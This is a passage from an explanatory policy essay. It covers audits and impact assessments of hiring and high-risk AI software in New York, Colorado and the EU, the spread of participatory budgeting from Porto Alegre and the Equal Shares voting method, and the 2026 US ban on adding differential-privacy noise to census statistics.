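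The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the software passes 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the law, although other discrimination laws would apply.

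Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only employers that rely on the software's score alone, give the score more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to dispute that decision. Wright and colleagues named the result "null compliance", meaning that when an audit is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, has decided it isn't covered, or doesn't use such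 software.

Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Hiring software may be that fair, but employers with worse ratios may not have published them.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which took hundreds of hours and found more audits. By November 2024 it had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. It found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers had erased an earlier audit by posting a new one at the same web address.

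Missing data could also hide poor results. Suppose, in the example above, 20 more people applied without giving their sex, and the software rejected all of them. If they were all women, the true selection rate for women would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the impact ratio would be 0.70 instead of 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools that seemed to pass the 0.8 test could fail it once they accounted for applicants with missing data.

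The city relied on complaints for enforcement, but candidates who get no notice have little reason to suspect that software scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. That agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

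Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided hiring software altogether because of the law, even without enforcement. That could protect candidates from biased software, but it could also return them to biased human recruiters, whose selection rates nobody has to publish.

### Colorado repeals its assessments before they start

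Colorado's 2024 AI Act was more ambitious. It covered consequential decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care, whereas later state laws on the most capable AI models regulate the models themselves. Companies using high-risk systems would have had to assess them, run a risk management programme and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement that April while a lawsuit continued, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) also describes wider pressure, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's plan to delay its own rules. A bipartisan committee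 in Colorado had recommended the changes.

The new law does not require impact assessments. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) list assessments among the requirements it removed. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, companies must instead tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

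The bill defines human review unusually well. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision and look at the primary evidence, and may not default to the software's output. Such a review could help an individual more than an assessment would. But someone who gets a review sees only her own case, so she can't tell whether the software refuses people like her twice as often as everyone else. An assessment might find that kind of pattern before anyone is refused.

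Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing legal action. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that the work would require 0.4 of a full-time job. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

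### The EU postpones its assessments to December 2027

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The rule applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who could be affected, what harm the system could do, how humans will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a national regulator of the results.

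The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 27 covers, because technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up the national authorities. The regulation also lets organisations reuse parts of their privacy assessments and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire to simplify the impact assessment.

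ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a critique from a civil society group, argues that the delay will encourage companies to rush systems to market before the rules apply. Companies have a reason to do so because the regulation's high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must make their existing systems comply by August 2030.

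A mandate can survive a delay, as Colorado's postponed election audits showed. The EU's delay could be just as useful if the standards and authorities are ready by the end of 2027. If they aren't, governments will have the same reason to postpone again.

### Four choices that decide what a rule can do

| | Who assesses | Who can read the result | What the result triggers | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
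| Canada's directive | The department | Anyone | Safeguards that rise with the score | The Treasury Board |
| New York's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor whom the employer hires | Anyone, in summary | Nothing beyond publication | The city's consumer and worker agency |
| Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | The company using the system | The attorney general, on request | A duty to report any discrimination found | The attorney general |
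| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Nobody | No assessment to read | Notices, and human review on request | The attorney general |
| EU Article 27 (from December 2027) | The organisation using the system | The regulator, and the public in summary for many public bodies | Notice to the regulator | National regulators |

New York has the most independent assessors and the weakest consequences. In Canada, a high score leads to real restrictions, but the department calculates the score itself. A city could combine the two by having an independent auditor calculate the ratio and requiring employers to stop using software that falls below 0.8 until they can justify it. That would give employers even more reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the city would first need to stop letting them make that decision.

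The most useful addition to any of these rules would probably be a complete list of the systems that need an assessment. A missing assessment would then be evidence of a violation. AI Now's proposal started with such a list, but a complete list is hard to compile when the regulated organisations supply the information. City & State (2026) reports that even New York City's government relies on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use.

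### Who decides which harms count

Two papers from 2021 argue that the organisations involved will shape what an assessment measures. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes harms from impacts. A harm is something that happens to a person, such as losing a home after a wrongful refusal of benefits, and an impact is what the assessor records to represent it, such as an error rate. An organisation will tend to prefer a measure that suits its existing work, even if it is a poor guide to what people go through.

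In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst argues that regulators need a private company's cooperation because its staff know the most about the system. But the company also wants to make money and avoid lawsuits, so it will tend to interpret its duties narrowly. Selbst therefore doubts that assessments will soon lead companies to fix problems early, but thinks they could still be worth requiring because even partial compliance would leave documents that help governments write better rules.

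In New York, auditors of hiring software have to report on sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. An older applicant whom the software always rejects could suffer a serious harm that never appears in the audit. Gerchick and colleagues cite Groves and others, who attribute this narrow scope partly to industry lobbying.

Canada's scoring shows the same problem in a public institution. The questions about data are worth up to 55 points and those about effects on people up to 52. A system that got the maximum on every impact question and zero on everything else would score 31%, only Level II. No real system would have that profile, but under these weights a department's answers about data and project management can count for more than the possible effects on the public.

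Canada's directive once left out harms to federal employees, and criticism from outside the secretariat helped to get them included. Metcalf and colleagues are right that an assessment can't be a neutral record of harm, but people who know which harms it leaves out can press for their inclusion, provided they can read the assessment and someone is required to revise it.

Selbst hoped that governments would learn something even from partial compliance, and the results have been mixed. Canada's assessments helped build a public register. Researchers learned a lot from New York's audits about how to write an audit law, but almost nothing about whether hiring software discriminates, because nobody knows which employers are missing from the audits.

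### The case for starting with a self-assessment

The best argument for self-assessment is that a government can start quickly. A department's staff already know what data their software uses and what happens to people it rejects, while an outside auditor would have to ask them. Canada didn't need to create an agency or train a new profession. The directive also made the assessment part of launching a system, which departments were going to do anyway. The American city trials suggest that making assessments part of existing work helps.

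A modest rule can also become stricter. Canada started with a form that few departments used, then required earlier publication, made expert findings public and widened the rule's coverage. Colorado passed a demanding law in 2024 and ended up with no assessments. Both relied on self-assessment, so the contrast is weak evidence in its favor. The larger difference is that Canada's government was giving orders to its own departments, while Colorado was regulating companies that could sue and lobby.

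The main danger is that departments will learn to produce the score they want, because they know the questions, the points and the thresholds. The secretariat could check for this by comparing how many projects score just above 80% for mitigation with how many score just below it. If 15 projects had 62 or 63 points and only two had 60 or 61, the secretariat should ask for the evidence behind the last few answers. A few honest teams might have added a safeguard to reach the threshold, which the deduction is meant to encourage, so the secretariat would need to check whether those safeguards exist.

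## Copying the mechanism to other places: participatory budgeting

Participatory budgeting has spread much further than the algorithmic impact assessment, which governments changed each time they copied it, sometimes dropping the parts that could affect a decision. Residents of one Brazilian city began deciding how to spend its investment budget in 1990, and thousands of local governments have since run programs under the same name. Some let residents decide half of all new investment, while others let them choose a few benches and playgrounds.

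### How Porto Alegre's process worked

In 1985, Porto Alegre, a state capital in southern Brazil, was about to hold its first free mayoral election since the 1964 military coup. A union of neighbourhood associations asked the candidates whether they would give the community control over the city's finances. *The Power of Ambiguity* (Ganuza and Baiocchi, 2012) follows the idea from there. The winner talked about participation but didn't create the councils the associations wanted. The left-wing Workers' Party won the next election, and its mayor, Olívio Dutra, had participatory budgeting running by 1990–91.

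The associations had originally proposed councils made up of their own representatives. Dutra's administration instead opened the meetings to every resident and gave each an equal voice, so the associations no longer spoke for everyone else.

Over a year, residents met in their districts to propose projects such as paved streets, schools and clinics. They elected delegates, who negotiated with one another and city officials over capital spending, the money for building things rather than paying wages. In Porto Alegre, the delegates decided all new capital spending.

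The city also reorganised its administration so that it could carry out what the meetings decided. Ganuza and Baiocchi describe four changes:

1. It closed almost every other route to investment money. Councillors who received a request from a resident told the resident to take it to the participatory budget, which made it harder for politicians to trade public works for support.
2. A new planning office, placed above the municipal departments, gathered all the demands and coordinated the response. Each department appointed staff to attend the meetings, help residents draw up workable projects and answer for the progress of the work.
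3. Residents decided in several stages, using criteria of social justice to rank their proposals.
4. The city raised more money. It made its main taxes more progressive, linked rates to inflation and pursued tax evaders. Property tax grew from 5.8% of city revenue to nearly 18%, and total income roughly doubled in ten years.

Suppose two districts have 30,000 residents each, and 60% of the streets are unpaved in one and 10% in the other. If the city follows a social-justice rule that divides paving money in proportion to those percentages, the first district gets 86% of it (60 ÷ 70), even if more people from the second district come to the meetings.

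The tax reform gets less attention than the meetings, but residents could make major spending decisions only because the city had a lot of money to spend. Porto Alegre raised almost 60% of its own budget, while Brazilian municipalities typically received about two-thirds of theirs from higher levels of government.

Some activists still thought the process was too narrow. The union of associations stayed out because it wanted to debate how Brazil financed its cities rather than fight over pieces of a small budget. Voters were more enthusiastic, and re-elected the Workers' Party in 1992, 1996 and 2000.

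### From a party programme to a global procedure

Participatory budgeting spread first through the Workers' Party, which had created it. Of the 225 Brazilian municipalities with more than 100,000 residents, 27 adopted it between 1989 and 1996. Wampler's *The Diffusion of Brazil's Participatory Budgeting* reports that the Workers' Party governed 21 of those 27. Every Workers' Party government in a city of that size adopted it between 1989 and 2004, partly because the party ordered its mayors in large cities to do so after 1996. Ganuza and Baiocchi report that the early adopters generally introduced administrative reforms as well.

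From 1997, mayors from rival parties accounted for about two-thirds of the new adoptions in large cities. In Wampler's statistical model, cities that had taken part in a national competition for innovative government had about 1.8 times the odds of adopting between 1997 and 2000. Taking part no longer predicted adoption in 2001 to 2004, and Wampler suggests that by then mayors didn't need a special network to hear about the idea.

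The model is less helpful on electoral pressure. Cities were more likely to adopt participatory budgeting when the left held more council seats in the earlier period, and when it held fewer in the later period, though the second result is only weakly significant. Wampler suggests that mayors may adopt it to take an issue away from a strong left, or to claim the policy as their own when the left is weak. Because this argument fits both results, it is little help in predicting where the next adoption will happen. The regional pattern is clearer. In the south, where voters closely associated participatory budgeting with the Workers' Party, the party governed nearly 90% of the cities that adopted it between 1997 and 2004, compared with about a third elsewhere.

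The international phase began in 1996, when a United Nations conference on cities in Istanbul named Porto Alegre's process a best practice. The official description presented it as a series of open meetings with fair and transparent decisions, and hardly mentioned the reforms around them. Tax reform had helped make the original process work, but according to Ganuza and Baiocchi, promoters sometimes presented higher revenue as one of its results.

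According to *Incorporating Time into Policy Transfer Studies*, Porto Alegre promoted itself by creating an office for international relations, sending its mayors abroad to give presentations, joining networks of cities and hosting the first World Social Forum in 2001. Its earliest foreign imitators were mostly left-wing governments in Latin America and Europe that shared its politics. Later adopters in Africa, Asia and the United States had weaker ties to the city, and by the mid-2010s new adopters were copying the versions used by earlier imitators.

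By then the main promoter was, surprisingly, the World Bank. *The World Bank and the Globalization of Participatory Budgeting* (Goldfrank 2012) estimates that the bank had supported related projects in at least 15 countries since 2002, with loans and grants of at least $280 million. The bank also ran courses, paid for regional training centres and published research. Goldfrank dates the handover from the Workers' Party to about 2003. The party had just won Brazil's presidency, but it then failed to promote the process from national government.

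That sum was less than a tenth of 1% of the World Bank's main lending. Northern European governments paid for much of the research and promotion. The bank's own experts also had doubts. Anwar Shah, who headed public sector governance at the bank's institute, edited the bank's book on participatory budgeting in 2007. A year later, he listed the process among approaches that had not met high expectations for improving basic services.

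### How many governments have it

Published estimates rose quickly until the pandemic.

| Source and date | Estimated processes worldwide |
|---|---|
| Updated edition of an earlier worldwide study, 2013 | 1,269 to 2,778 |
| *Hope for Democracy*, 2018 | 7,059 to 7,671 |
| World Atlas, 2019 edition | 11,690 to 11,825 |
| World Atlas, 2020/21 edition | 10,081 before the pandemic, 4,032 after |

The first estimate appears on a web page about the study, *Updated study participatory budgeting worldwide*, published by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). The second comes from Dias (2018), in *Hope for Democracy*. Oficina, a Portuguese organisation that recruits researchers in each country, produces the Atlas and gives its latest totals in *Orçamentos participativos no mundo*. The most recent count, 4,032, was taken at an unusual time for many local governments and gives little indication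 of how many later resumed participatory budgeting.

The total also depends on the definition used. Oficina's *World Atlas of Participatory Budgeting* (2021) includes a process only if participants decide how to spend some of an institution's budget and the institution then carries out their decisions, so it excludes consultations. It includes processes in schools, companies and associations, so the total is not a number of cities. The Atlas sets no minimum sum, so a process controlling all of a city's new investment counts the same as one controlling a thousandth of it.

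National laws account for a large share of the world's participatory budgeting processes. A 2003 law in Peru made participatory budgeting compulsory for all 2,040 of the country's regional and local governments. In the 2018 estimate, Peru had 2,000 to 2,100 processes, more than a quarter of the world total. Ecuador made it compulsory for its 221 municipalities in 2010. Chile relied on persuasion, and President Michelle Bachelet set a target of 100 active processes by 2018. Oficina reports that most municipalities resisted, and Dias counts only 40 to 50 processes.

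Peru's law clearly produced more adoptions than Chile's target, but it is harder to say whether they work. Dias writes that the Peruvian process declined into a mere formality soon after the law passed. Goldfrank is more hopeful, finding mixed results that had improved over time. A World Bank study of 600 Peruvian governments found about 150,000 participants a year, an average of 250 per government, but attendance alone doesn't show that the process works. The bank also criticized officials who obstructed participation or refused to carry out what residents had chosen, and a law that requires meetings does not by itself prevent either.

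Governments that adopt participatory budgeting voluntarily can be just as half-hearted. According to *Participatory budgeting* (Wampler and Touchton, 2017), officials in Uganda now invite selected residents, who can neither propose projects nor vote on those the officials put forward. This process would not meet the Atlas's definition of participatory budgeting, but people still call it that.

### Did it spread because it was vague?

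Ganuza and Baiocchi argue that once promoters of participatory budgeting had separated the meetings from the administrative reforms, they no longer had to say how much power the meetings should have over the government. People with opposite aims could therefore support the same procedure. In the Andes, both the US government's aid agency and activists from Hugo Chávez's socialist government in Venezuela promoted it. In England, a how-to page from a group called the PB Unit listed different arguments to use with different councillors, such as local empowerment for Greens and "restoring trust" in government for conservatives.

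Goldfrank's account of the World Bank supports this. Some Bank staff wanted to give poor people more power, much as the Workers' Party had. Others saw participatory budgeting as a way to make cities more businesslike, and thought it would go well with privatisation and smaller payrolls. A procedure with a fixed political purpose would probably have lost the support of one group or the other.

But vagueness can't explain why some governments adopted participatory budgeting and others didn't. Chile's municipalities had the same flexible procedure available and mostly turned it down. Peru's adopted it because they had to, and many Brazilian mayors did so because their party told them to. The two phases are also less distinct than Ganuza and Baiocchi suggest. Wampler found weak versions in Brazil itself, including one under a Workers' Party mayor whose party had persuaded him to adopt it.

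Dias and Simone Júlio, in the opening chapter of *Hope for Democracy*, see the same flexibility as a strength and credit the "methodological and conceptual elasticity" of participatory budgeting for much of its geographical reach. Wampler, McNulty and Touchton (2018), in *Participatory Budgeting*, likewise attribute its rapid growth to an appeal that extends from left-wing activists to development agencies. The two camps largely agree about how participatory budgeting spread, but disagree about whether the versions adopted elsewhere were still worth having.

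The effect of adapting participatory budgeting depends on which part a government changes. In rural Kenya, residents often choose projects such as wells for farmers and herders, and try to reach consensus before they vote. Powerful people can dominate an open discussion more easily than a secret ballot, but residents still decide. Uganda also adapted the process to local conditions, but its changes removed the residents' decision altogether, so the process could no longer change what the government does.

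Wampler compared participatory budgeting in eight Brazilian cities by measuring how much of the new investment budget residents could allocate. He sorted the mayors into "entrepreneurs", who staked their careers on the process, "advocates", who gave it partial support, and "pro forma adopters", who gave it little.

| City | Type of mayor | Share of new investment open to residents |
|---|---|---|
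| Porto Alegre | Entrepreneur | 100% |
| Ipatinga | Entrepreneur | 50%, or nearly 75% with state and federal funds |
| Recife | Advocate | About 10% in 1995–96, over 50% by 2001 |
| Santo André | Advocate | 20% to 50%, with a government veto |
| São Paulo | Advocate | About 25% to 35% |
| Belo Horizonte | Advocate | Over a third in 1993–94, 17% by 2003 |
| Blumenau | Pro forma adopter | About 15% |
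| Rio Claro | Pro forma adopter | Under 5% |

In the four advocates' cities, an average of 47% of delegates said they always or almost always had the authority to make decisions. The proportion was higher in the entrepreneurs' cities and lower in those of the pro forma adopters. Wampler concludes that organisations promoting best practices should look more closely at who will run them, and discourage governments that are likely to adopt them only for form's sake.

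The study covers only eight cities, and Wampler used the budget shares and survey answers to help classify the mayors, so it isn't surprising that these measures match the categories. The budget shares are still the most useful figures in the study. They show that cities with the same programme on paper differed at least twentyfold in how much they let residents decide, and that a single city's share could rise or fall a lot within ten years.

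### Fewer infant deaths in Brazil

The best evidence that participatory budgeting improves people's lives comes from Brazil. In *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil*, Gonçalves (2014) compared changes between 1990 and 2004 in municipalities that adopted the process with changes in those that didn't. If, for example, infant deaths fell from 40 to 28 per 1,000 births in adopting cities and from 40 to 30 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the process would be 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 births.

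Gonçalves found that adopters raised the share of their budgets spent on health and sanitation by two to three percentage points. Infant mortality fell by an additional one to two deaths per 1,000, or about 5% to 10% of the 1990 rate. The two results are consistent, because clean water, sewers and basic clinics help keep babies alive.

Touchton and Wampler (2014), in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, studied about 250 of Brazil's largest cities over two decades. They found that cities with participatory budgeting spent more on health care and had fewer infant deaths, and the difference grew with time. In cities that had kept the process for more than eight years, they estimated that infant mortality was almost 20% lower, after accounting for other political and economic differences.

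Neither study could assign the process at random. Comparing each city with its own past controls for fixed differences, such as geography, but not for a reforming mayor who took office when the meetings began and would have built sewers anyway. This problem is serious if, as Wampler's adoption data indicate, every Workers' Party government in a large city adopted the process up to 2004, because researchers then have few examples of what such a government would have done without it. Cities run by other parties provide some comparisons, as do later years, since only 73% of the party's cities with more than 50,000 people had the process in 2005 to 2008. The effect also grows over time, perhaps because the process takes years to work, or perhaps because cities that keep it for years are better governed in other ways.

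Even so, the results make it likely that the Brazilian process saved lives, especially since spending shifted towards services that could plausibly do so. They don't show that a more limited version would also save lives.

One reason is that many newer processes control little money. If residents allocate 0.5% of a city's budget and spend all of it on sewers, the share going to health and sanitation can rise by only half a percentage point, well short of the two to three points Gonçalves estimated. Portugal's first national process, in 2016, offered €3 million, or about 30 cents per resident. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halved the budget for its thirteenth cycle to $500,000 (Metcalf, 2026, *Cambridge halves participatory budgeting to $500,000 as 13th annual cycle kicks off*), or around $4 per resident. *Participatory budgeting in Europe*, a 2026 study from FEPS, a centre-left policy foundation,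 describes European processes generally as ways to select projects for discretionary spending.

Newer processes are also less likely to favour poor areas. Wampler and Touchton found that rules directing more money to neglected communities were far less common than in the 1990s. Open Government Partnership's *The Participatory (R)evolution* reports that participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre and Belo Horizonte spent more per person in low-income communities. It also cites an Indonesian study, which found that a process without a social-justice rule was unlikely to send money to poor neighbourhoods. One study from one country can't isolate the effect of the rule, but it is a reason not to use Porto Alegre's results to promote a process that has dropped the rule.

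Rich cities also have less to gain from participatory budgeting, because almost everyone there already has a sewer connection. A small process there could still be worthwhile if it brings in people who rarely deal with the council or produces better parks, but those benefits would need separate evidence.

### Changing how cities count the votes

Many newer processes end with a vote on a list of projects. Organizers usually rank the projects by votes and fund them from the top until the money runs out. A group that makes up 60% of voters can then win the entire budget.

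In 2020, the computer scientists Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron proposed an alternative, the Method of Equal Shares, which they and Grzegorz Pierczyński later extended to projects with different costs. The method gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can go only to projects that the voter supported.

Suppose a town has a budget of 100 and ten voters. Six vote for the same two parks, which cost 50 each, and four vote for a library, which costs 40. Ordinary counting funds the projects with the most votes, so both parks are built and the other four voters get nothing. Equal Shares starts by giving every voter 10.

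| Stage | Left for each park supporter | Left for each library supporter | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| First park funded | 1.67 | 10 | 50 |
| Library funded | 1.67 | 0 | 90 |

The first park goes ahead because it has the most votes, and its six supporters pay 8.33 each. They have only 10 left between them, which isn't enough for the second park. The library's four supporters have 40, exactly its cost, so it goes ahead too and all ten voters get something they wanted.

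In a real vote, people support overlapping sets of projects, so some supporters of a project may have already spent most of their money. The method handles this by finding the largest payment, *q*, that any supporter has to make. Those who can afford *q* pay it, and the rest pay whatever they have left. A project with cost *c* then has

effective votes = *c* ÷ *q*.

At each stage, the computer funds the project with the most effective votes. Suppose three people want a bench that costs 6, but one of them has only 1 left. The other two pay 2.5 each, so the bench has 6 ÷ 2.5 = 2.4 effective votes instead of 3. People who have already won something therefore still influence later choices, but less than before.

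The example also shows a drawback of the method, which left 10 of the town's budget unspent. Organisers can rerun the calculation with slightly larger allowances until they have spent as much as possible. That wouldn't help here, because the park supporters could afford the second park only with allowances of 16.67 each, and the town would then have to pay 140 for all three projects. The town would have to save the 10 or spend it some other way.

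Large projects are also harder to fund under Equal Shares. Unless organisers raise the allowances, a swimming pool that costs 60% of the budget needs the support of at least 60% of voters, because its supporters have to pay for it from their own shares. Under ordinary counting, it could win with far fewer votes if it got more than any other project. This is a reasonable objection for people who think a town should sometimes make one big investment, though the town could decide on such an investment separately.

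Wieliczka, Poland, used the method in 2023 to distribute one million złoty among environmental projects. Aarau, Switzerland, used it the same year to distribute 50,000 francs, a little over two francs per resident, and the Polish town of Świecie has also adopted it. These sums are small, but the method decided which projects the towns paid for, so it was past the prototype stage within about three years of its invention.

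Equal Shares was easier to introduce than most new mechanisms because the towns were already holding a vote or had decided to hold one, and needed only to change the final calculation. American cities were similarly much more willing to reword a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one. The change also takes no money or power from the mayor, who gives up the same budget however the town counts the ballots. It does take power from well-organised majorities, who may resist if a larger city tries it with a substantial budget.

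The method makes up for only part of what participatory budgeting lost as it spread to other places. It protects minorities who vote, but it divides the money equally among voters, not residents. If 1,000 people voted in the poorer of the two districts with unpaved streets and 3,000 in the richer one, Equal Shares would give the poorer district's voters control of 25% of the money. Dividing the money by unpaved streets would give that district 86%. A town could correct for this by giving larger allowances to voters from neglected districts. The software would need only a small change, but the council would have to agree on which districts deserve more.

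## Keeping the mechanism when those in power oppose it

Governments that copied participatory budgeting often weakened it by leaving parts out. A government can also remove a working mechanism entirely. Porto Alegre made participatory budgeting famous and had run it since 1990, but the city's mayor suspended it in 2017. On 4 June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to its statistics, less than five years after the Bureau first published census results protected by differential privacy.

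### The campaign against census noise

Alabama's lawsuit ended in 2021 without a ruling on whether the law allowed the noise. In September 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, America First Legal, a law firm co-founded by his adviser Stephen Miller, sued in Florida on behalf of a group of college Republicans. Columbia Gorge News reports that the plaintiffs argued that the Constitution forbids both differential privacy and the Bureau's estimates for dormitories, prisons and other group housing with missing data.

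The next month Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to investigate. In his letter, Banks complained that differential privacy "scrambles the populations of states and voting districts" and claimed that the census had miscounted the populations of 14 states and given six seats in Congress to the wrong states (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025).

Banks was wrong about the states, because the Bureau added no noise to state populations and so differential privacy can't have moved a House seat from one state to another. The state errors he cited, which the Bureau found through a follow-up survey, came from missing people or counting them twice. He also blamed the Biden administration for a method the Bureau had chosen in 2017, during Trump's first term, although officials set the final privacy-loss budget under Biden. His complaint about voting districts was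 more reasonable, because the Bureau did add noise to the block counts that states use to draw them. In March 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) likewise listed differential privacy among the causes of "substantial inaccuracies" in the 2020 census.

Some of the campaigners also wanted data on citizenship. The Center for Renewing America, founded by Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, had argued that while the Bureau used differential privacy, it would be "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even with a citizenship question on the census. A Republican bill, the COUNT Act, would have added the question and ended the Bureau's use of differential privacy, according to Reader Supported News' *The Republican Plan to Reform the Census*.

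*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) quotes the Center's statement as evidence that politics rather than science motivated the ban. Cynthia Dwork is one of the four inventors of differential privacy, and other leading computer scientists signed her article. The statement is good evidence of what one influential group wanted, but it doesn't establish why Commerce officials acted. The statement also leaves out a legal obstacle, since Title 13 forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that identifies an individual, whether or not noise has been added.

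The Florida lawsuit achieved much less than the political campaign. A three-judge court dismissed it in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long, and dismissed a new version in July because they lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that the court could remedy. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* follows the case to that point. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, it was no longer about noise but about how the Bureau fills in missing people. The Trump administration itself asked the justices to uphold the dismissal, in a brief by Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*. The Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) listed the appeal on the agenda for 13 November and showed no ruling by late November. Either ruling would leave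 the Commerce Department's order in force.

### An order with immediate effect

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), known as DAO 216-26, covers everything published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates the country's gross domestic product. It ranks the ways of protecting confidential data:

1. Coarsening, the preferred method, makes figures less detailed by rounding them, grouping them or giving ranges.
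2. Suppression withholds a figure altogether. The agencies may use it only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would make the statistics inaccurate or useless.
3. Noise infusion, which adds random values to data, "shall not be used for any statistical product".

The order makes accurate and objective information a "primary objective", but contains no analysis of how accurate the figures would be under the permitted methods. In its August article *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau said that noise had raised concerns about statistics becoming "less accurate and less trustworthy". It also said the ban covers swapping households between locations, so the Bureau can't return to the method it used in 2010.

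Georgetown CCF, a health policy centre, says in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) that its staff know of no precedent for the overruling of the agencies' technical experts. Commerce also gave the public no chance to comment. It used an internal directive, which does not require the notice and comment period that many federal rules do. In The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026), data users object that an internal directive was inadequate for such a large change. Dwork argues that the department bypassed procedures the law requires, though no court appears to have tested that argument.

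The Bureau consulted the public on how to compare methods and then chose to add noise to the 2030 block populations, but the order overturned that choice in a day.

### The case for putting accuracy first

Supporters of the order have a good argument that a Commerce Secretary, who answers to an elected president, has a better claim than the Bureau's staff to choose how much accuracy to give up for privacy. A committee of Bureau officials made that choice in 2021. Michael Hawes, who co-wrote the Bureau's 2022 account of its method, told a statistics conference in August 2026 that finding the right balance "is inherently a policy decision". Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports the session and agrees that the Bureau had long presented epsilon as a technical matter when it was a policy choice.

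The noise also did real damage to figures for small areas and even put people in blocks where nobody lived. Someone planning a bus route can't tell which of these figures are too high or too low, but can see when the Bureau has rounded a number or left it blank. Nobody had documented a case of anyone being identified from the census tables, so supporters can also argue that the Bureau accepted definite errors to prevent a harm that might never happen.

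If the order ends the use of noise, the Bureau might again publish each block's total population as counted, as it did until 2010. That would be a clear improvement, because it would answer the strongest objection to the 2020 method, that states must draw districts of equal population from altered totals. The data on details such as the race and age of a block's residents would probably be worse.

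### Why the ban may not make the figures more accurate

A secretary who wanted more accurate figures could have reduced the noise by telling the Bureau to raise epsilon or meet stricter accuracy targets. The order instead bans even small amounts of noise, while allowing rounding regardless of how much error it adds.

Suppose 50 villages each have four residents over the age of 90, and the Bureau rounds every figure to the nearest ten, so it publishes 0 for each village. A charity whose route covers all 50 villages would add up the figures and get 0 instead of 200. If the Bureau instead added Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1, each village's figure would typically be wrong by one or two people, and the errors would mostly cancel out in the total. The charity's total would fall between about 180 and 220 in 95% of cases, provided that the Bureau published negative figures unchanged, which its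 2020 system did not do. The Bureau could also publish a county total, but it can't anticipate every route a charity might choose.

The Bureau has kept one random method that avoids this bias, called probabilistic rounding. It rounds a 4 up to 10 with a probability of 40% and down to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 4. The standard deviation of the error is 4.9 people, compared with 1.4 for the Laplace noise. The department has banned the noise, but Hart reports that the Bureau may use this kind of rounding if a committee approves it for each product, though not for the 2030 census.

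Coarsening can also fail to protect anyone. Dwork builds on an example from the economist Nathan Goldschlag, who criticised the order in the Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data*. In the example, a county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau can't reveal how many people any one company employs, so it publishes only totals for pairs of companies. The staff numbers here are invented.

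| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
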